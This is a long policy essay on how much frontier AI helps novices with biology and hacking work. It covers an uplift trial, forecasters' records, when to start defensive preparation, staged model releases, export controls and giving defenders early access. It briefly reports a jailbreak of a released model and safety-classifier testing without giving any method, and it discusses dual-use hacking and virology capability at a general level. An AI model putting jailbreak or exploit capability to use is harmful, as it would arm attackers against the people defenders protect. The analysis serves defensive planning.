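An uplift trial tests whether a model's knowledge helps a person succeed at a task. The largest public one in biology began in June 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the then-current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, four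 hours on how to use language models.

The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. To meet the main endpoint, a participant had to complete three of them: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

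Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few participants succeeded, the result is compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

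The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains why so few finished in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A participant's chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each task. If the chance for each task were 40%, about 6% of participants would complete all three, and one or two lucky people could change the result.

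The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. In the group with AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these novices, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

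The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, most of the models participants had used were out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The work was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory. But the setting also made the models look weaker, because 40% of the participants who could have shown a model a photograph of their work never did.

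Whether later models would help novices more depends on why the participants failed. Better chatbots might change little if the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing rather than reading, but they would remove the obstacle if the problem was bad advice from the models. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found a good deal of bad advice.

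Rodriguez and colleagues' best example is the DNA assembly task, which begins with picking the right fragments from a list of 17, a choice that takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. By the reanalysis's count, only 29 went into their last attempt with both the right fragments and the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the success rate for the manual part of the task looks about twice as high as before. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, though better advice alone does not produce a finished virus. They concede that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, and repeating the trial would settle more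 than reanalysing the old one again.

AISI has found larger effects on a narrower task. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a protocol comes before carrying it out, and Hong and colleagues' participants also made more progress on the early steps than on the last ones.

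The precautionary classifications were therefore early, given what novices could finish in mid-2025, but the buffer requires an early warning. Toner had judged a few months before that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun. A trial with no clear effect is consistent with that judgment, because a capability can be foreseeable before it exists. The warning would have been false only if the capability had then taken much longer to arrive than anyone needed to prepare, and the evidence from 2026 models suggests that it did not.

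### How forecasters have scored

Expert forecasts can cover questions that have no trend line, such as whether someone will use a capability once it has spread. Researchers usually ask both specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions in many fields but no special knowledge of this one.

Superforecasters and domain experts have both mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 of them in 2022, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests of mathematics, general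 knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters did so by more.

A wrong forecast in biology matters more for the buffer. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but o3 already matched that team when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested it in April 2025. A laboratory that had scheduled its preparations by that forecast would have been ready at least five years after a model reached that test score.

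The same institute then asked forecasters to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial, and this time they erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 people was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

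Forecasters thus underestimated how well the models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help a novice. A planner cannot correct for both errors by moving every date earlier. The errors also vary. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, since forecasters need known outcomes to calibrate their predictions.

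After learning the trial's result, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They gave those answers before Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the failure to advice that newer models get right. That finding makes the 2026 figure in particular look low, but no one has tested it by repeating the trial.

AI may at least make forecasts easier to repeat. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by a margin so small that it could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won clearly. An agency could therefore use such programs to rerun hundreds of forecasts every week, which would help it notice a change sooner. But programs that match the professionals may still be inaccurate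 about AI progress, on which good human forecasters have been wrong as a group.

### The latest safe starting date

People who protect secrets have long had to prepare for a machine that does not exist yet. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that secures most internet traffic. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Let *x* be how long the data must stay secret, *y* how long it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* how long until the quantum computer exists. The data are in danger if

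*x* + *y* > *z*.

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Work on replacing the encryption must therefore start early enough to cover both the time the replacement takes and the time the last message sent under the old encryption must stay secret. If hospital records must stay private for 20 years, the replacement takes 10, and the quantum computer arrives in 25, a hospital that starts now will expose the records it sends in the last five years before the change. To protect them all, it would have had to start five years ago.

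For most misuse of AI, *x* is zero. A criminal cannot record a water utility's control system today and attack it in that state after the utility has replaced it. With *W* for the expected date of wide availability and *T* for the time preparation takes, Mosca's inequality becomes a rule for the start:

latest start = *W* − *T*.

The *x* term applies again where old equipment stays in use. Suppose a manufacturer ships pump controllers with the old design until its new one is ready, and customers keep them for ten years. Unless someone replaces them early, the last ones sold will remain open to attack for ten years after the preparation is nominally complete.

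Encryption also shows why a long warning matters. Peter Shor published the quantum algorithm that breaks public-key encryption in 1994. The US standards agency NIST asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. Its draft plan from later that year would end the use of the vulnerable methods by 2035, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set the same deadline in 2025. If the change finishes on time, it will have taken four decades from the first clear warning. Chrome, Signal and Apple's iMessage already use quantum-resistant methods to agree on keys, but it is slower to replace the digital signatures and certificates that prove identity, and the encryption inside old industrial equipment. Meanwhile, the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break the encryption has fallen. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, calculated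 in 2025 that fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could break a common form of it, down from the 20 million he and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019.

No AI capability has come with that much notice, and AISI's cyber trend gives a rough estimate of how little there was. The estimate assumes that an operator needs 18 months to protect a system against a model that can carry out eight-hour hacking tasks, and that an open model with the same ability follows the first closed one after six months. The dates below count from the release of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025.

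| Basis for the date | Closed model can do eight-hour tasks | Open model follows (assumed) | Latest start for an 18-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months, as estimated in November 2025 | End of 2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2027 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months, as estimated in February 2026 | August 2027 | February 2028 | August 2026 |
| AISI's actual test results | By May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2025 |

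Judging by the actual results, the deadline for starting preparation had passed six months before AISI made the first of the two estimates, so an operator who followed the best trend available at any point would have started too late. Open models may take longer than six months to match this jump, which would recover some of the lost time, but an operator cannot count on that.

A single expected date is a poor basis for the rule even without such surprises. If the capability is as likely to arrive before *W* as after it, a project timed to finish at *W* has an even chance of being late. An operator who will accept only a 10% chance of being late should subtract *T* from the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, and should also use a pessimistic estimate of *T*.

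Institutions tend to need a long time to prepare (a long *T*). The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for makers of connected products, in September 2022. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, more than five years later. Britain's planned AI-powered national cyber defence may also take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

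A slow project can also finish on time but defend against the wrong threat. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) points out in *Certifying Ghosts* that the Commission published its proposal ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that the act assumes manufacturers can usually fix a flaw before attackers use it. In the data he cites, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous protection by AI security agents, which his employer develops, so his remedy deserves more caution than his dates. The dates support a narrower conclusion, that the managers of a five-year project should still be able to change parts of it in the fourth year.

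### Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

The starting date tells an operator when to begin if the capability is coming. Whether to begin at all depends on how likely it is to come and on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the harm occurs without preparation, *L* the loss that preparation would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost. Preparation is worth its cost on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

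If a measure costs 2 and would avoid a loss of 20, the threshold probability for taking it is 2/20, or 10%. At a probability of 15%, the measure avoids an expected loss of 3, which is more than it costs. At 5%, it avoids only 1.

*L* includes only the loss that preparation would avoid, since few measures prevent a harm completely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, specialists estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, supposing that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would avoid about two thirds of the expected loss.

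For rare disasters, the hardest part of applying the rule is estimating the probability, *p*. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage, including outbreaks from laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the loss is $1 trillion, eliminating the risk for that year would be worth $50 million at the low end of that range, $3 billion at the median and $10 billion at the high end.

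Preparation need not wait until experts agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that defence planners prepare for plausible and very damaging events without agreed probabilities. People need only agree on whether the probability is above the threshold. Two advisers who put the probability at 15% and 60% should both pay 2 to avoid a loss of 20, because both estimates are above the 10% threshold.

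Waiting for better evidence can avoid spending on an unnecessary measure, but it can also make a necessary one less effective. At a probability of 15%, the measure that costs 2 and avoids a loss of 20 yields an average net gain of 1 if it starts now. If the operator instead waits until the threat is certain, it pays only when the measure is needed, but the late start avoids only a fraction *f* of the loss. The average gain is then 0.15 × (20*f* − 2), which exceeds 1 only if *f* is above about 43%. Starting late on a software update that takes two weeks adds little to the loss, so waiting is sensible. A vaccine factory that opens a year after the attack may avoid much less than 43% of the loss, so its builders have to start on weaker evidence.

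A low threshold produces many false alarms. If ten threats each have a probability of 10%, an operator who prepares for all of them at the example's prices pays 20 in total. On average, one of those preparations will be needed and will avoid a loss of 20, so the policy breaks even although the other nine look like waste. This calculation leaves out the damage that repeated alarms do to trust. A water utility that has twice rebuilt its systems for an attack that never came may ignore the third warning, and a ministry may cut the budget. Forecasters can limit that damage by publishing the probability with each warning, so that people don't mistake a 10% chance of an attack for a prediction that it will happen.

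Forecasting matters less for measures that are useful anyway. If a measure brings a benefit *b* even when the forecast fails, it is worth taking when *p* × *L* + *b* > *C*, so the threshold probability falls to (*C* − *b*)/*L*. With a side benefit of 1.5, the measure that costs 2 needs a probability of only 2.5%. Once *b* reaches *C*, no forecast is necessary. For example, tested backups protect a hospital against ordinary criminals and failed disks as well as AI-assisted attacks, and better disease monitoring also catches natural outbreaks.

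Measures without such side benefits can be built in stages. For a small part of the total cost, an operator can draw up the plan, survey the equipment and sign an option with a supplier, then delay the main spending until a specified event triggers it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends triggers tied to observable results, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. The trigger must come early enough to leave time for the remaining work. The first model to complete all of AISI's eight-hour tasks would have been a clear trigger, with roughly six months left before open-weight models caught up, given their usual lag. An operator who had already done the first 12 months of an 18-month project could have finished in time.

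## How much can release decisions lengthen the interval?

Defenders who start late may still finish in time if the capability spreads more slowly. Developers and governments have six main ways to slow the spread, and each makes a different group of people wait.

| Decision | Who has to wait | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Everyone outside the company, including defenders | The company releases it, or a rival offers an equivalent |
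| Admit selected users first | Everyone the company has not approved | Wider release, or a rival's equivalent |
| Sell to the public with safeguards | People who want the blocked skills, and honest users whose requests look similar | A jailbreak, or a rival with weaker safeguards |
| Delay open weights | People who want to run or alter the model unsupervised | Someone publishes these weights or equally capable ones |
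| Secure the weights against theft | Spies, criminals and rivals who would rather steal than train | A successful theft, which helps everyone else only if the thief shares the weights |
| Limit access by government order | The customers named in the order, often foreigners | The government lifts the order, or a developer outside its reach catches up |

Since a substitute can also end the buffer, the date of wide availability is

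*W* = min(*W*₁, *W*₂, *W*₃, …),

where each term is the date at which one developer, or one thief, would put the weights in public hands. Suppose three developers would publish in months 12, 18 and 20. If the earliest waits an extra year, *W* moves only from month 12 to month 18, and the other six months of its restraint gain nothing. If the developer due in month 18 also waits, that adds just two months.

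Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but keep the weights, so restricting access to one of those models does not directly change *W*. But it keeps the model away from people who would try to bypass its safeguards and from rivals who would train on its answers, and it lets the company choose who uses the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds, in a game-theoretic model, that the developer's best choice is usually to give defenders a timed head start.

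### From GPT-2 to Fable 5

Developers have released language models in stages since 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica of the full model in August, so OpenAI controlled public access for about six of the nine months.

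Anthropic used a stricter form of staging for Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it announced that eleven large companies and foundations, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, would get the model, with up to $100 million in free use. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview but hoped to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than the public dates suggest. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic planned to monitor the partners' use without blocking it, because security work requires the same requests an attacker would make.

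OpenAI admitted more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks users' identities, offers companies a separate route, and keeps its most permissive track for invited researchers and teams. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that permits more security work. OpenAI gave the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber a more limited release through Daybreak, its cyber-defence initiative. In *Cut Off*, Leicht took this as a sign that selective access would continue beyond the Mythos case.

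On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Hours later the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security that set up a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. CyberScoop called the order scaled-back. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with Mythos-level skills.

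One week later, on June 9, Anthropic made such a release. It sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic reported that outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. As Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public release came less than three months after the judgment that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards in that last week, or its June 2 statement may have been overcautious. Outsiders could not easily tell which, and Anthropic alone made the decision to release.

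### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreigner working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites legal commentators who regard this as the first use of export controls on access to a running model, rather than on chip shipments or weight transfers.

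Officials relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 they allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of approved US organisations. They lifted the controls on June 30, as the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Anthropic announced the end of the controls.

The order probably didn't keep anything from attackers. It followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of what that jailbreak had exposed. Several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, the order withheld skills that anyone could already download, while taking Mythos 5 away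 from the defenders who were using it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have feared that the same jailbreak would unlock more capabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so nobody outside the government could check its reasoning.

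The dispute led Anthropic to train a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its strongest future models and their safeguards.

### Wider access from July to December

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 soon afterwards but offered its strongest defensive functions only through Daybreak. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen its cyber safeguards for defenders through Daybreak.

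Anthropic meanwhile looked for ways to let people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. From August 21, business customers could have it scan their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not instruct the model to do anything else. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack, which a user who receives only a finished patch cannot do.

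On October 6 Anthropic replaced its single list of vetted security users with three tiers. By December all three included Mythos 5.2, a later version of Mythos. The tiers also covered Opus 5.5, which Anthropic called its most capable cyber model yet on the page for its *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 to the public, with classifiers screening its use, six months after it had kept Mythos Preview from general release.

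### How much of this time did Anthropic control?

Anthropic's June 2 prediction allows a rough check. The company expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* attributes an earlier, wider estimate of 6 to 18 months to Anthropic's staff but gives no source.

A rival had already caught up on one measure when Anthropic made the June prediction. On April 30, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, AISI published results for another developer's model, GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that it solved 71.4% of AISI's expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview kept its lead for longer in building working exploits. According to a July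 report by the trade publication SC Media, GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.6 later passed it. The first rival therefore took between three weeks and three months to catch up, depending on the skill.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) credits Anthropic with a longer lead, describing Mythos Preview as substantially better at cyber work than every other model released during the study's sample period. The AISI scores are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim, but the exploit-building results fit it better.

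Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, however, and there is little evidence of a third or fourth with similar capabilities. SC Media mentions two candidates. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology calls its Tulongfeng system China's version of Mythos, and the Japanese company Sakana AI claims that Fugu Ultra, which coordinates several models, matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. The first follower arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast, but these two companies' claims about their own products are not enough to confirm the forecast for the rest.

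When OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, caught up, it also restricted its strongest cyber functions, partly at the government's request. Criminals therefore still had no freely available substitute, and the interval lasted longer than Anthropic's lead. It would have ended at once if a rival had published the weights of a comparable model.

Whether an open-weight developer had caught up by the autumn depends on which scores one trusts. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. It never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated corporate network, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

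In August, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 close to the one CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos. By Z.ai's score, an open model came close to Mythos Preview after four months, while by Epoch AI's index none had done so after six. Defenders would be safer planning for four months, although that figure relies on a developer's report about its own model.

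How much time Anthropic's restriction gained depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April with no new safeguards, any attacker could have paid to use it that day. Compared with that, the restriction delayed attackers who depend on commercial products by at least four months. It may not have delayed the first equally capable downloadable model, since open-weight developers were already working to their own schedules. However, it could have slowed those who distill frontier models. According to reports that Leicht cites, distillation accounts for part of the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier. No one has measured how much the restriction slowed them.

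Restricting a model also delays some attackers more than others. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a setup experts spent months designing recovered all nine targeted flaws, while an autonomous one recovered none. The paper discusses the counterargument that this result favours restrictions, because a typical attacker without a frontier model has no expert-designed setup to fall back on. Skilled groups can build one, so restrictions delay them less. The counterargument weakens once somebody publishes a good setup, because other attackers can copy it.

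### Choosing the defenders

A company that restricts access to a model has to decide who can use it. In 2025, policy researchers developed a method for cybersecurity called "differential access". The developer first measures what the model can do in attack and defence and sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then rates possible users on how much depends on them and whether they can use the model well and keep it safe.

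The ratings lead to one of three policies. For low-risk skills the developer promotes access, for instance by publishing the model or subsidising its use. For medium risks it manages access, with identity checks and controls on what each user may do. For skills that would give an attacker the powers of a state, it denies access by default and makes a few exceptions. Even then some defenders should get the benefit, because attackers may obtain similar skills by other means and would face targets that had never had the chance to prepare. The proposal illustrates the policies with four schemes:

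- An accelerator gives security start-ups and established vendors early access and money to build products for critical infrastructure.
- An authorisation scheme lets a large number of vetted researchers use attack skills, such as writing exploits, under monitoring.
- A rapid response force brings together a small, trusted group of the most important defenders to find flaws and try out new tools.
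- A testing service keeps the model in the hands of one operator, perhaps a government, which attacks other organisations' systems for them and reports the weaknesses.

Project Glasswing began as something close to the rapid response force, and OpenAI's trusted access resembles the authorisation scheme. SC Media, citing Reuters, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA began scanning government systems with Mythos after the export controls ended, which is close to what the testing service would do.

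The weak point is that the stronger the model, the more competent a user must be to get access. People may depend heavily on a rural hospital or a small water company that has nobody who can run such a tool or protect the account. Woodward and Rogoyski describe these as trailing-edge organisations, with old systems and little money. They face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot use the AI defences that might help.

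The entry rules of 2026, for example, shut out the organisations whose security is worst. There is a good reason for each rule, since a thief who broke into a badly protected account would gain access to the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a Defense tier that is open even to individuals, with a decision promised in two days, but organisations that apply must use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from December 15. The Red Team tier, for authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems, also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Only 25 people per organisation may use the top tier, and Anthropic reviews each application to it with the US government.

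Few organisations have been given access in any case. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations then had access to Mythos, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Lobbying favours those who can afford it, and a small utility may not even know that it can ask for access.

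Organisations that can't meet the competence requirement can still benefit from products that return only finished results. Under the October rules, a security firm can run the model for a client, who receives reviewed findings without ever instructing the model. Software suppliers can help even more, because one repair to a widely used program protects every customer who installs it. But somebody at the hospital still has to install the repair, perhaps on a machine that cannot be switched off during the day. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Wider access to a model that finds flaws would worsen that problem for a hospital with no one to fix them.

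### Countries at the back of the queue

Before 2026, late access mostly resulted from local law. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the AI governance research centre GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection, and found that delays had become rarer. Europeans waited for the world's top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though programmers could use the model from the start.

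In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not withhold any public models from Europe, but they gave only selected users access to Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. GovAI suspects that American national security concerns now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

Leicht expects the scarcity to persist because several causes reinforce one another. Developers fear misuse and distillation. They are also short of computing power, which every additional user takes up, so they may not think a foreign customer is worth the trouble. And a government that gains control over access for security reasons may later use it as leverage in trade talks. Leicht made this forecast in May. It fits the export-control order issued a month later, but not the fact that officials lifted the order within three weeks.

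The order showed how quickly a country's defenders can lose a tool. They had no notice and usually no contractual remedy, and allies were not exempt at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Under an earlier American rule, countries would at least have known how they would be treated. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

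Open weights protect a country from losing access, since no government can withdraw a model that the country already runs on its own computers. However, they do not give its defenders a head start, because an open model with the dangerous capability reaches them on the same day as everyone else, which is the day the adaptation buffer ends. The supply of open models is not guaranteed either, because many of the best ones are Chinese, and China's government could restrict future releases.

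Governments can also bargain for access to frontier models. Leicht proposes that allies offer developers cheap energy and sites for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee this access. A developer that broke its contract would lose the power supply to its data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski are more doubtful about assurances in general. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

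Some of the protection reaches other countries without any agreement. When an American company fixes a browser or an operating system, users in Nairobi can install the update as soon as users in Chicago can. Late access does more harm where a country relies on software that few others use, such as its own tax system or railway signalling, because no foreign partner has a reason to examine it. Even without a frontier model, that country's government can start to fix unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which are the weaknesses that the campaigns reviewed by Woodward and Rogoyski relied on.

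## When does giving defenders access first protect anyone?

Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders finish protective work, such as fixing a program and getting the fix onto users' machines, before attackers have an equally good AI model. In two formal models of this situation from 2026, a head start can help, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its length because that depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

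### The older problem of disclosing a software flaw

Software security has faced a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the company that makes the program and keep quiet while the company writes a patch. Publishing the flaw at once would warn users but also show attackers where to look. Permanent secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, and it gives the company little reason to hurry.

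*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a public body chooses the length of a protected period, after which it publishes a software flaw. The vendor knows the deadline and decides when to release a patch. Vendors typically take longer than is best for society because users bear much of the damage from attacks, so the public body shortens the period to speed them up. A limited period works better than immediate publication because it gives the vendor time to write a patch, and better than secrecy because the flaw will be published even if the vendor delays.

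Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, the public body can set a shorter deadline. But those users can make things worse for everyone without a workaround, and the total cost to society sometimes rises.

The software industry settled on giving vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before it is made public, with a possible 30-day extension. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, this works if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and users install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, because many people with similar models can find the same flaw and quickly turn a patch into an attack.

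Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which publishing flaws can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find new ones. Such a hacker would attack anyway, so publication helps the hacker little, and users who install the patch benefit. If AI makes flaws easy for everyone to find, keeping a flaw secret protects less than it used to, but defenders can still have a better model than attackers for a while.

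### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the logic of disclosing a flaw to releasing a model. The defenders selected for early access correspond to the vendor, and an attacker who obtains a substitute for the model corresponds to one who rediscovers the flaw.

He considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to get a substitute through theft, distillation or a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, so they become dangerous when a model is easy to get. Defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that look after software, often can't get a substitute either.

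A substitute must be good enough for a particular task and usable by a particular group. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, but it recommends running them on at least 64 specialised processors. Publication may have ended a national laboratory's wait for a substitute, but it did little for a small hospital without that hardware.

Commey assumes that each group obtains a substitute at a constant rate, λ (lambda), so its chance of getting one in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. If λ is measured per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. If a group could get a substitute by several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose a rival's release and a successful theft would each take ten months on average. Each has a rate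 of 1.2 a year, which gives a combined rate of 2.4 a year and an average wait of five months. Perfect security against theft would raise the average wait to ten months, because the group could still get a substitute from the rival's release.

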